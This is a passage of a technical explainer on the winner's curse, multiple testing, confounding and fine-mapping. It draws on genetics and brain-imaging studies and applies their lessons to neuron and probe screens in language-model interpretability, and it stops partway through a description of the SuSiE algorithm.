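FDR control doesn't remove the bias, because it doesn't change the estimates of the true hits. On the BH list in the example, the true hits have an average measured correlation of 0.154 and the 12 false ones average about 0.145, so a reader could hardly tell them apart by strength. On new prompts, the average over the whole list would fall from 0.153 to 0.09. Huang and colleagues also found, in gene-activity simulations, that the estimates were too high even after FDR correction and that the excess grew as power fell.

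### What happened in genetics

An early study of psoriasis compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 other people at 480,000 genetic variants, then re-measured some of the strongest associations in 10,000 new people. *The projack* (Zhou and Wright, 2015) lists ten of these variants, and all ten had odds ratios closer to 1 in the new sample. The variant with by far the highest z-score, 15.3, had an odds ratio that fell only from 2.79 to 2.64. Another, with a z-score of 4.2, fell from 1.37 to 1.09, losing almost three quarters of its effect on a logarithmic scale. This fits the formula, since a variant that scored far above the threshold would have passed it without any luck.

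*Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (Palmer and Pe'er, 2017) examined whether the bias could account for failed replications in genetic studies of quantitative traits. Of 332 papers that reported both associations with these traits and attempts to replicate them, 100 had enough data to analyse. Together they had re-tested associations at 1,652 separate places in the genome. If the original effect sizes had been accurate, 1,498 of the associations should have replicated at the 0.05 threshold, but only 793 did. Correcting the effect sizes for the winner's curse lowered the expected number to 888.

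Much of the remaining gap seems to come from how the papers reported their samples. Many gave only the maximum sample size, even though some variants had data from fewer people, so the re-tests looked more powerful than they were. In 13 papers, the new sample also had a different continental ancestry from the first. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected effects predicted 458 replications out of 707, and 457 occurred. But these papers are only 12% of those collected, and the original teams did all the re-testing, so independent teams might have replicated fewer.

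### Correcting the estimates without new data

**Conditional likelihood** finds the μ that makes the observed z-score most likely, given that the unit passed the threshold. In practice, this means solving the formula above for μ from the observed z-score, with the negative side included. Palmer and Pe'er used a version of this method.

The conditional likelihood correction is very sensitive to small differences in measured correlation near the threshold. Suppose three units with a true correlation of 0.10 pass the Bonferroni threshold with measured correlations of 0.174, 0.183 and 0.196. The correction changes these to about 0.01, 0.10 and 0.17. The second estimate is right, but the first is almost zero and the third has barely changed.

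Forde and colleagues found that, in simulations with a million variants and a significance threshold of 5 in 100 million, this method's estimates were usually further from the truth than the uncorrected ones. On one half of their height data, the simplest version more than tripled the mean squared error. These results are consistent with Palmer and Pe'er's good prediction, because they were predicting a total over hundreds of associations, where errors in opposite directions can cancel.

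**Empirical Bayes.** This approach uses the scores of all the units, including those that failed the threshold. If p(z) is the density of z-scores across the whole screen, Tweedie's formula gives the average true value behind a score of z:

E(μ | z) = z + d/dz ln p(z)

Where the density falls steeply, many more units lie just below z than just above it. Chance is therefore more likely to have raised a unit to z than lowered it there, so the formula subtracts a lot. In the million-unit example, a unit that just passes BH has a measured correlation of 0.138, which the formula reduces to 0.077. This is 77% of 0.10, because such a unit has a 77% chance of being a true one.

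The example assumes that the researcher knows p(z) exactly. In a real screen, they must estimate its slope in the far tail, where there may be only a dozen units. Correlated units make this harder because they form clusters in the tail that can produce false bumps in the fitted density.

A simpler method, the FDR inverse quantile transformation, avoids estimating the density. It replaces each p-value with the lowest FDR level at which BH would keep the unit, then converts that level back into a z-score. After this adjustment, the unit that just passes BH at 10% has a correlation of 0.052. Forde and colleagues found the method about as accurate as the better empirical Bayes methods.

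The researcher can imitate a re-test with a **bootstrap**, which draws people (or prompts) at random from the original data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the old one. This leaves out about 37% of the people. The researcher selects hits in the new sample, measures them again in the people left out, and repeats the process many times. The average drop between the two measurements estimates the bias, and the researcher subtracts it from the original result. Huang and colleagues used 200 repetitions and got more accurate effect sizes when power was low or moderate.

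Forde and colleagues' version needs only the published estimates and standard errors. It adds random noise to every estimate, ranks the results, and measures how far the top-ranked ones exceed their original values. Across their body mass index and height data, the method cut the mean squared error by about 40% on average.

But a bootstrap starts from data that already contain the lucky scores, so it may not remove all of the bias. Zhou and Wright tested an established bootstrap program on data from 89 people with randomly assigned disease labels, so every true effect was zero. The corrected estimates for the top-ranked variants were still well away from zero. Most versions of conditional likelihood had the same problem.

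All of these methods need a fair number of independent hits. Forde and colleagues suggest at least 30 for empirical Bayes, the bootstrap and the FDR transformation. In one half of their diabetes data, 31 variants passed the strict threshold, but they represented only about two separate signals. Chance had lowered those signals in that half, so 29 of the 31 variants had larger effects in the other half, and every correction moved the estimates in the wrong direction. Correcting a list of 31 neurons that all respond to the same feature would be just as risky.

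### Measuring the selected units on new data

The most direct remedy is to estimate the correlations on prompts that were not used for selection. If the new prompts come from the same source as the old ones, the estimates are right on average, without a formula or a guess about the other units.

Splitting a fixed set of prompts to do this gives the screen less power and makes each new estimate noisier. Zhou and Wright's method, the projack, reduces these problems by reusing the data. It divides the people into five or ten groups, ranks the genetic variants using all but one group, measures them in the group left out, and averages the results over all the groups and many random divisions. In most of their simulations, the estimates were nearly unbiased. But each estimate is the average effect of whichever variant holds a given rank, which may be a different variant in each division.

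Selecting units again on the new data brings back the winner's curse. When the 125 BH candidates are re-tested with a Bonferroni correction on 1,000 new prompts, the roughly 40 true units that pass have an average correlation of 0.133 on those prompts, although their true correlation is 0.10. The new estimates are unbiased only if the researcher reports them for all 125 candidates.

Pooling the old and new prompts also brings back part of the bias. For the true units on the BH list, the pooled average would be about 0.127, halfway between 0.154 and 0.10. Palmer and Pe'er note that genetic studies often pool the two samples to increase power.

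### Brain imaging had the same problem

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity through changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called voxels. A scan has 40,000 to 500,000 voxels. In the 2000s, researchers correlated this activity with personality and emotion, and some reported correlations above 0.8 from very small samples. One study of 13 people found a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one region and distress at social rejection.

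Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, a paper first titled "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", argued that such numbers were too high to be plausible. Noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

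The reliability of a measurement is its correlation with a repeat of the same measurement. Vul and colleagues estimate that it is about 0.8 for good personality scales and at most about 0.7 for fMRI. Even if personality and brain activity were perfectly correlated, the measured correlation would be only about 0.75.

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" (Vul et al., 2009) surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles about how they had computed their correlations, and received replies for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the trait, picked the voxels with high correlations, and reported those correlations from the same data. This is circular because the selection guarantees a high result. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by picking the neurons that best track hallucination and then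 reporting how well they track it on the same prompts.

Some of the criticised researchers replied that they had already corrected their thresholds for the number of voxels. This correction protects against false hits, but it further inflates the surviving correlations.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were too high but attributed this mainly to small samples and strict thresholds. Choosing brain regions in advance doesn't solve the problem if researchers then emphasise only the significant results. With 20 people and a significance threshold of 0.001, significant estimates of a true correlation of 0.3 average 0.73.

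Yarkoni also pointed out that low power makes a widespread effect look local. If half the brain has a correlation of 0.3 with a trait, a small study will find one or two regions with very high correlations and miss the rest. The million-unit screen has the same problem with a Bonferroni correction, because it reports about 11 units at a correlation of 0.18 when 1,000 units have a true correlation of 0.10. A researcher could easily conclude that a handful of specialised neurons handle the behavior.

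Larger datasets later showed that correlations between brain measures and traits are typically weak. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets with a total of about 50,000 people. In a carefully cleaned sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation between a brain measure and a trait was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. Correlations measured in 25 people, a typical sample size for imaging studies, could be off by 0.5 in either direction. Even with 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were at least twice their true size.

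Marek and colleagues also trained models to predict a trait from many brain measures combined. The correlation between the predicted and actual trait averaged 0.46 in the training data and 0.17 in new data.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected to using the training figure as an estimate at all. They showed that a model can reach a correlation of about 0.5 on its training data even when the trait values have been shuffled. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, removed the inflation, and samples of 75 to 500 people were then enough for five of the six traits they tried.

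In response to that objection, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran the same code on a larger and more varied dataset. Only 31% of the associations replicated with 1,000 people, and none did with 75. They also warned that cross-validation stops being a fair test once researchers use it to choose between models. In a competition to detect autism from brain scans, cross-validated results kept improving as teams spent more time with the data, but the models with the best results did worse on unseen data. Both sides agree that an effect size must come from data the model wasn't trained on. They disagree about how many people a study needs, which depends mostly on how strong the true effect is.

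A score that cannot be negative is biased upward even without any selection. Goltermann, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies*, measured how much of the variation in brain tissue at five fixed voxels goes along with body mass index. In the full sample of 3,401 scans, the strongest voxel had a value of 3.6%. In random samples of 25, it averaged 9.1%, and a voxel with no relationship at all averaged 5.6%. Chance explains most of this, because random variation can only push a share of variance up from zero. With 25 people and the seven other variables in the model, an unrelated voxel should average about 6%. Cross-validation gave mostly negative scores in small samples, which revealed the problem, though a few results were still inflated.

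### Choosing the best unit, layer or steering strength

In interpretability, the winner's curse can appear wherever a researcher compares several scores and reports the best one, even without a p-value. The most obvious case is the top unit of a screen, which in the million-unit example has a measured correlation of about 0.20, twice its true value. Reporting absolute correlations adds the bias that Goltermann and colleagues' results illustrate. With 50 prompts, a unit unrelated to the behavior has an average absolute correlation of 0.11.

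Choosing the best layer inflates the result less than choosing the best unit, because there are fewer layers than units. Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the model's activations, on each of 34 layers and tests all the probes on the same 500 prompts. If each probe had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were independent, the highest score would average about 74%. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the bias. If the layers' scores had a correlation of 0.8, the highest score would average about 72%.

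Choosing among more options inflates the best score further. Trying the last token, the average and the maximum on every layer gives 102 combinations, and the best of 102 independent scores would average about 75%. Picking the token position where a unit best separates the two classes inflates its score in the same way.

Steering means adding a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its output. Researchers usually have to try several multiples, because a small one does nothing and a large one can make the text incoherent. If ten multiples each have a true success rate of 40%, and the researcher tests each on 100 separate prompts, the highest measured rate will be about 48%. Testing that multiple again on new prompts would give about 40%.

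Cross-validation doesn't remove the inflation from these choices if the researcher uses the cross-validated scores to make them. The best of 34 layers still has the highest of 34 noisy scores, so it should be measured again on prompts that influenced neither the training nor the choice of layer. Sparse regression also needs separate test prompts. A regression on hundreds of thousands of neurons can fit a few thousand training prompts perfectly even if the labels are random, so its accuracy on those prompts is almost no evidence about the neurons it selects.

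## Can a neuron pass every correction and still not represent the attribute?

Yes, because the corrections described so far only limit how many neurons are selected by chance and how much chance inflates their scores. A neuron's correlation with hallucination can be real but exist only because the neuron responds to long answers, or to a topic on which the model often makes things up. A correlation can also be real but too small to matter. And the p-value can be far too low if the researcher counts related prompts as independent.

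### With enough text, almost every unit passes

The usual null hypothesis is that the correlation is exactly zero. This is rarely true of a unit in a language model. All the units process the same text, and an attribute such as hallucination goes along with many features of that text, so most units will have at least a faint correlation with it. Running a model on more text is cheap, and with enough observations the test will detect even the faintest correlation. For a correlation of 0.01 and a million independent observations,

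z = 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10

The p-value is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, far below the Bonferroni threshold for a million units. Yet the unit explains only 0.01% of the variance in the labels. If half the labels are positive and the activations follow a bell curve, its AUROC is about 0.506, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Suppose the units' true correlations are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 1,000 prompts, the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1.05, almost the same as the 1 expected by chance. With a million prompts, the standard deviation is 10, and about 59% of units pass the Bonferroni correction.

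A minimum-effect test avoids this by changing the null hypothesis. The researcher chooses the smallest correlation that would matter, r₀, and tests whether the true correlation is larger than that in absolute value:

z = (|r| − r₀) × √n

This approximation works well for weak correlations. With r₀ = 0.05, a unit with a true correlation of 0.01 has almost no chance of passing, and more data makes that chance even smaller. But to detect a true correlation of 0.10 with 80% power at a threshold of 5 in 100 million, this test needs about 15,200 prompts, compared with about 4,000 for an ordinary test.

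The right minimum correlation depends on what the researcher wants the unit for, and they should choose it before seeing the scores. A unit needs a correlation of about 0.35 to work by itself as a detector with an AUROC of 0.7. A much lower minimum makes sense if the attribute may be spread over thousands of weak units, just as geneticists would have learned little about depression if they had discarded every variant with a small effect.

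### Tokens and templates are not independent observations

The formula z = r × √n assumes independent observations. Tokens from one prompt share a topic and a style, and so do prompts that a researcher makes by putting different names into the same template. Suppose each group has k observations, and a unit's activations on any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the group's average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

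[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Independent observations would give σ²/k. The extra factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

If all observations in a group have the same label, the effective number of observations is n divided by the design effect, and the corrected z-score is the original divided by the square root of the design effect. Suppose the million observations above are 100 tokens from each of 10,000 prompts, with ρ = 0.2. The design effect is 20.8, so the million tokens are equivalent to about 48,000 independent observations, and the z-score falls from 10 to 2.2.

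Reusing templates can inflate significance just as much. Suppose 2,000 prompts come from 40 templates, 50 from each, and every template produces only hallucinated or only correct answers. A unit with a measured correlation of 0.20 appears to have a z-score of 8.9 and a p-value below one in a quintillion. If ρ, the correlation between the unit's activations on prompts from the same template, is 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, so the corrected z-score is about 2.3 and the p-value is 0.02. The effective sample size is about 127 prompts. Generating 200,000 prompts from the same 40 templates would raise it only to 133, so the researcher needs more templates.

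The size of the error depends on how the labels are distributed. If the labels also vary within groups, the design effect becomes 1 + (k − 1)ρρ′, where ρ′ is the correlation between the labels of two observations in the same group. When every template gives half hallucinated and half correct answers, ρ′ is slightly negative and the design effect is below 1, so the uncorrected test is too strict.

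Geneticists have the same problem with relatives. Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, grouped siblings by family when computing standard errors. In their simulations, more distant relatives, such as cousins, could still make the standard errors too small in an ordinary association analysis. Likewise, grouping tokens by prompt isn't enough if the prompts share templates.

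A researcher can also shuffle labels between whole templates. With ten templates, five for each label, there are only 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.008, however many prompts each template produces. A p-value as low as 5 in 100 million requires at least 28 templates, split equally between the two labels.

### Length, topic and tone

A confounder is a third factor that affects both the unit and the label. Hallucinated answers may be longer than correct ones, concern more obscure subjects, or have a more hesitant tone. If a unit correlates at 0.5 with answer length, and length correlates at 0.3 with hallucination, the unit will correlate at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 with hallucination even if the two are not otherwise connected.

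This correlation will pass every test described so far. Its expected z-score is 4.7 with 1,000 prompts and 6.7 with 2,000, high enough to pass the Bonferroni correction. It will also persist on new prompts from the same source, because length and hallucination are correlated there too.

Topic can have an equally strong effect. In this example, a neuron responds to music and ignores everything else:

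| Topic | Hallucinated answers | Correct answers | Average activation, hallucinated | Average activation, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure musicians | 400 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Capital cities | 100 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 500 | 500 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

Within each topic, the neuron's activity is the same on hallucinated and correct answers. In the combined data, its average is more than twice as high on hallucinated answers, because most of them are about musicians.

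### How genetics dealt with ancestry

In genetics, the main confounder is ancestry. An early solution was to study families, but relatives are hard to recruit, and genome-wide studies needed very large samples. Geneticists therefore developed ways to correct for ancestry in samples of unrelated people.

**Genomic control**, from 1999, assumes that ancestry inflates the test statistics of all variants by the same factor, λ. Most variants have no effect on the disease, so the typical variant shows how large the inflation is:

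λ = median of z² / 0.455

Without inflation, the median of z² is 0.455 and λ is 1. When the statistics are inflated, genomic control divides every z² by λ. Bouaziz, Ambroise and Guedj (2011) tested this method on simulated data in *Accounting for Population Stratification in Practice*. In one simulation, they mixed two closely related Chinese populations and λ was 1.009, well below the 1.05 that researchers usually consider safe. The uncorrected test still gave significantly more false positives than it should have, and so did genomic control, because dividing by 1.009 barely changes z².

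Genomic control suits neuron screens even less. It divides every score by the same number, λ, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so a neuron that ranks high because it correlates with topic still ranks high. λ may also be large because a large share of units really do correlate with the attribute, and then the correction removes true findings.

**Principal components** are the main directions along which people's genotypes vary, and they often follow geography. *Mixed logistic regression in genome-wide association studies* calls their use in the 2006 program EIGENSTRAT a major breakthrough. Researchers include the first few components in the regression to test whether each variant predicts the disease beyond what ancestry predicts. In simulations by Bouaziz and colleagues, only regressions that adjusted for these components or for population labels consistently kept false positives at the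 intended rate.

Even this correction can leave some confounding. From 2012, a series of studies reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. They relied mainly on estimates of genetic variants' effects from the GIANT consortium, which had combined 79 height studies covering 253,288 people. Each of the 79 had corrected for ancestry with principal components. In one test, variants that raised height tended to have become more common in Britain over roughly the last 2,000 years. The correlation was only 0.078, but with millions of variants the p-value was 1.55 × 10⁻⁶⁵.

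Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, repeated this test with effects from UK Biobank, a single study of 336,474 people of British ancestry. The absolute correlation shrank to 0.009 (p = 0.077). In the GIANT data, letters more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to get slightly inflated estimates. The two datasets agreed closely on which variants affect height, and the bias was tiny for any one variant, but it added up over the whole genome.

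Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, independently found the same weakening. The signal was weak or absent in the British sample even without a correction for ancestry, so they attribute the weakening mainly to the sample's uniform ancestry rather than to better statistics. Earlier researchers had also replicated the signal in a dataset of siblings, which ancestry should not have confounded. But a computational bug had left that dataset confounded too, and the signal disappeared in the corrected version that its creators later released.

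A linear probe on a language model adds up many weak correlations in the same way. Suppose topic correlates at 0.5 with the label, and 1,000 otherwise independent units each correlate at 0.02 with topic. Each unit correlates at only 0.01 with the label, but their sum correlates at about 0.27.

**Family designs** address the problem more directly. Chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a variant a child inherits, so differences between siblings don't reflect ancestry. If one sibling has two copies of a letter and the other has one, the analysis uses their deviations from the family average, +0.5 and −0.5. Howe and colleagues applied this method to 178,076 siblings and 25 traits. Compared with an ordinary analysis, the associations shrank by 47% for educational attainment and 10% for height, but hardly at all for body mass index. Ancestry accounts for only part of the shrinkage, because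 parents' genes also affect the home a child grows up in, and people tend to choose partners who resemble them.

Howe and colleagues also repeated the selection test in 149,174 people with height data. The correlation within families was 0.012, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.003 to 0.020. This is evidence that selection did favour taller people, although the correlation is much weaker than the 0.078 from the GIANT data.

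### Controlling for confounders in a neuron screen

The simplest remedy is to stratify, which means comparing hallucinated and correct answers within each topic, length band or template, and averaging the differences. In the example with musicians and capital cities, this correctly gives a difference of zero. To get a p-value, the researcher shuffles labels only within each topic. Stratifying also prevents differences between tasks from dominating a probe trained on several of them. But it fails if a topic has only hallucinated or only correct answers, since there is nothing to compare.

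Regression can adjust for several confounders at once, but the adjustment is only as good as the researcher's measurements of them. Suppose the correlation of 0.15 in the earlier example came from obscurity instead of length, and the researcher's measure of obscurity had a reliability of 0.7. After adjustment, a correlation of about 0.05 would remain, enough to pass a Bonferroni correction with 20,000 prompts.

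Adjusting for the wrong variable can also hide a real finding. A model's uncertainty about the answer may cause its hesitant tone. If a neuron tracks that uncertainty, adjusting for tone would remove part of the correlation the researcher wants to find. Adjusting for the principal components of the model's activations as a stand-in for topic has the same risk, because the attribute may be one of the main directions along which the activations vary.

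Matched pairs of answers play the same role as siblings. A researcher can sample several answers to each question, keep the questions that received both a hallucinated and a correct answer, and compare a unit's activity within each pair. Both answers share the question's topic and template, so these cancel out. Pairing can also increase power. If a unit's activations on the two answers have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 30% smaller than with the same number of unpaired answers.

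Unlike the letters that siblings inherit, hallucinations aren't assigned to answers at random, so the hallucinated answer may still be longer or contain more names. With written pairs, such as "The film was wonderful" and "The film was terrible", a unit may respond to the word "terrible" rather than to negative sentiment. The researcher should balance the pairs for length and test the unit on pairs with different wording.

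A negative-control attribute varies with the suspected confounder but not with the attribute of interest. To test whether a supposed hallucination neuron is responding to topic, a researcher can take only correct answers and label them by topic, such as obscure musicians or capital cities. A neuron that responds only to hallucination shouldn't separate the two groups. If the tested neuron separates them about as well as it separated hallucinated from correct answers, topic is the more likely explanation.

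*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for position as a confounder in a related setting. Its probes predicted whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when researchers patched it into the model. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising only a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, which a probe could learn only from position. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than their counterparts in the second control, so position can't explain the whole result. The average difference was about 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

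### Control tasks

The random label for each position is a version of the control task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang studied probes that identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do this only by memorising which label belongs to which word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

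A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the control task, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo's activations represent parts of speech. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second, but the second had higher selectivity, possibly because individual words are harder to identify from it.

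Later papers questioned the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that control tasks don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study. Another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. In fact, they contain the identity of each word, which is enough to look up its label.

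### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar comparison by randomising the network instead of the labels. It calls a false finding a "dead salmon" only when a complete analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. In its main example, the BERT with random weights, the directions that correlated with sentiment were principal components of each layer's activations, averaged over each of the 300 sentences. A simple probe on the same network also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not trained on.

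The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure. *Estimation error* includes results that change with the sample or random seed, and failure to correct for multiple tests. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly, as when a researcher looks for one neuron but the attribute is spread over hundreds. *Non-identifiability* means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, for instance because several mechanisms are each sufficient for the behavior. A *mismatch between the measurement and the claim* occurs when, for example, a researcher treats a probe's success as proof that the network computes the attribute.

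The random BERT combines estimation error with such a mismatch, but it is the easy case because a correction for multiple tests handles it. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

To find such cases, the paper compared trained models with 100 randomised versions of each. On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the randomised versions. Their advantage grew in later layers, so training may have had some effect that wasn't statistically significant. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on the randomised versions.

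A third experiment used the small model Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time, the randomised versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors the model first uses to represent each token. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the activations still explained about 38% after passing through all the random layers. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which suggests that the trained layers add information about location.

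Above-chance results in a random network are not necessarily statistical errors. In a random BERT, each token still has its own fixed vector, so reviews containing "awful" and reviews containing "wonderful" have different average vectors. The random layers transform this information without erasing it. A random neuron is therefore an arbitrary function of the words in a review, and its true correlation with sentiment will rarely be exactly zero.

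More data can therefore make a random neuron pass correction. If its true correlation with sentiment is 0.05, its expected z-score is 0.9 with 300 sentences but 7.1 with 20,000, which passes Bonferroni. That result supports the claim that the neuron correlates with sentiment, but not that the network learned to represent sentiment. For the same reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that a layer lacks information about parts of speech because it does no better than a random one. Much of that information is already in the token embeddings.

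A neuron screen needs a slightly different comparison, because neuron 512 in a random network does not correspond to neuron 512 in the trained one. The researcher can instead run the whole screen on each random network and record the highest score or the number of hits. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, which is low enough for one test of the highest score but not for separate tests of a million neurons.

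### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each sampled latent from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other examples activated the latent. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped at the largest model size, but the random networks scored lower at the smallest sizes.

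In another control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise at every occurrence, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. The scores fell almost to chance. This fits the explanation that random networks score well because they preserve the identity of words. Latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score for the descriptions is not evidence that SAEs find anything of interest in trained models, though they don't claim that SAEs find nothing.

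Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the latents' directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, they could move only slightly from their random starting points. A third version fixed the encoder, which largely determines what text activates each latent. These baselines scored 0.69 on a test of how well individual latents match known concepts, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on the interpretability of their latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's knowledge.

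The test of known concepts is much like a neuron screen. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, as in the Gemma 2 2B experiments, some can match a concept well even if their directions are close to random. A high-scoring latent may therefore show that the model's activations contain the concept without showing that the SAE has found the direction the model uses.

### What each comparison rules out

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What may still explain the hit |
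|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled across all prompts | Chance, including the effect of trying many units | Topic, length and other confounders |
| Labels shuffled within topics | Chance and differences between topics | Confounders that vary within a topic |
| Random weights | Information that gets through an untrained network | Confounders that the network learned to represent |
| Matched units | Properties that the hit shares with its matches | Anything the researcher didn't match |

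Confounding can still explain a neuron's correlation with hallucination even if the neuron outperforms those in a random network. Training may produce neurons that track an answer's length or topic much better than any random neuron. Such a neuron would easily outperform the random networks without having any specific connection to hallucination.

Comparing a neuron with matched neurons can help show whether it only responds to answer length. Suppose the neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with length and 0.15 with hallucination. The researcher finds 200 other neurons in the same layer with similar average activity and about the same correlation with length. If their correlations with hallucination are also around 0.15, the neuron is probably just one of many that respond to length. If they average 0.03, length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researcher must make this comparison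 on new prompts, because the neuron, unlike its matches, was selected for its high score on the original ones.

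## When many neurons carry the same signal, which one should be named?

Researchers often cannot tell from the data which one neuron to name, and should name a group instead. If ten neurons rise and fall together and all correlate with hallucination, the one with the highest correlation may change from one sample of prompts to the next. Geneticists have the same problem with neighbouring variants. They now list the plausible candidates and estimate the probability that the list contains a variant that affects the trait.

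### Why the top variant is often not the causal one

Linkage disequilibrium comes from the way people inherit DNA. Before a parent passes on a chromosome, its two copies swap long segments. The cuts rarely fall between variants that lie close together, so those variants stay together for many generations. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, note that a typical study of one region contains many pairs of variants with correlations above 0.99, and some that are identical in every person sampled.

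Genome-wide studies rely on these correlations. According to *Strategies for fine-mapping complex traits*, a few hundred thousand "tagging" variants stand in for most of the common variation in the genome, which keeps the tests cheap. But the variant with the lowest p-value in a region, called the lead variant, is more likely to be a stand-in than to have a biological function. The study may not have measured the causal variant.

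Even when a study has measured the variant that affects the disease, chance can give a different variant the higher score. Suppose two variants have a correlation of 0.95, only one of them affects the disease, and the study is large enough to give that one an expected z-score of 6. The other variant then has an expected z-score of 0.95 × 6 = 5.7. The difference between the two scores averages 0.3 and has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.95)), or 0.32, so the wrong variant gets the higher score in about 17% of studies. Reducing this to 5% takes three times as many people as the original study. If the correlation is 0.99, it takes about 15 times as many, and if the variants are perfectly correlated, no sample is large enough to tell them apart.

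Several causal variants in one region can also produce misleading associations. Wang and Huang (2022), in *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases*, simulated a non-causal variant that correlates with two causal ones. Its measured effect was 7.8, compared with 5.8 and 5.3 for the causal variants. In another simulation, two correlated causal variants had opposite effects that partly cancelled, and neither would have been significant after correction for multiple tests.

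### Posterior inclusion probabilities and credible sets

Fine-mapping is the attempt to narrow a region down to its causal variants. A variant's posterior inclusion probability (PIP) is the probability, given the data and the model's assumptions, that the variant has a nonzero effect in a regression that includes all the variants in the region. This is easy to compute if exactly one of them has an effect. The Bayes factor of variant j, BF(j), measures how much better the data fit if j has an effect than if no variant does. If all the variants are equally likely beforehand,

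PIP(j) = BF(j) / (sum of the Bayes factors of all variants in the region)

When the researcher assumes little about the effect size, BF(j) is roughly proportional to exp(z²/2). Suppose the two variants above have z-scores of 6.0 and 5.7. The ratio of their Bayes factors is exp((36 − 32.5)/2), or about 5.8, so their PIPs are 0.85 and 0.15. Both variants have tiny p-values, but the evidence that the first is the causal one is far from conclusive.

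A 95% credible set is a group of variants with at least a 95% probability of containing one that has an effect. To build it, the researcher adds variants from highest PIP to lowest until their PIPs add up to at least 0.95. Here the set contains both variants, because the first has a PIP of only 0.85. If the z-scores were 8.0 and 7.6, the first variant would have a PIP of 0.96 and form a credible set by itself.

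SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), the method of Wang and colleagues, extends this to regions with several causal variants. It treats the total effect as a sum of L single effects, each belonging to one unknown variant:

1. Start with all L effects at zero.
2. Subtract the current estimates of the other effects from the trait.
3. Compute the single-effect PIPs on what remains, and update the estimate of this effect.
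4. Repeat for each effect in turn until the estimates settle.

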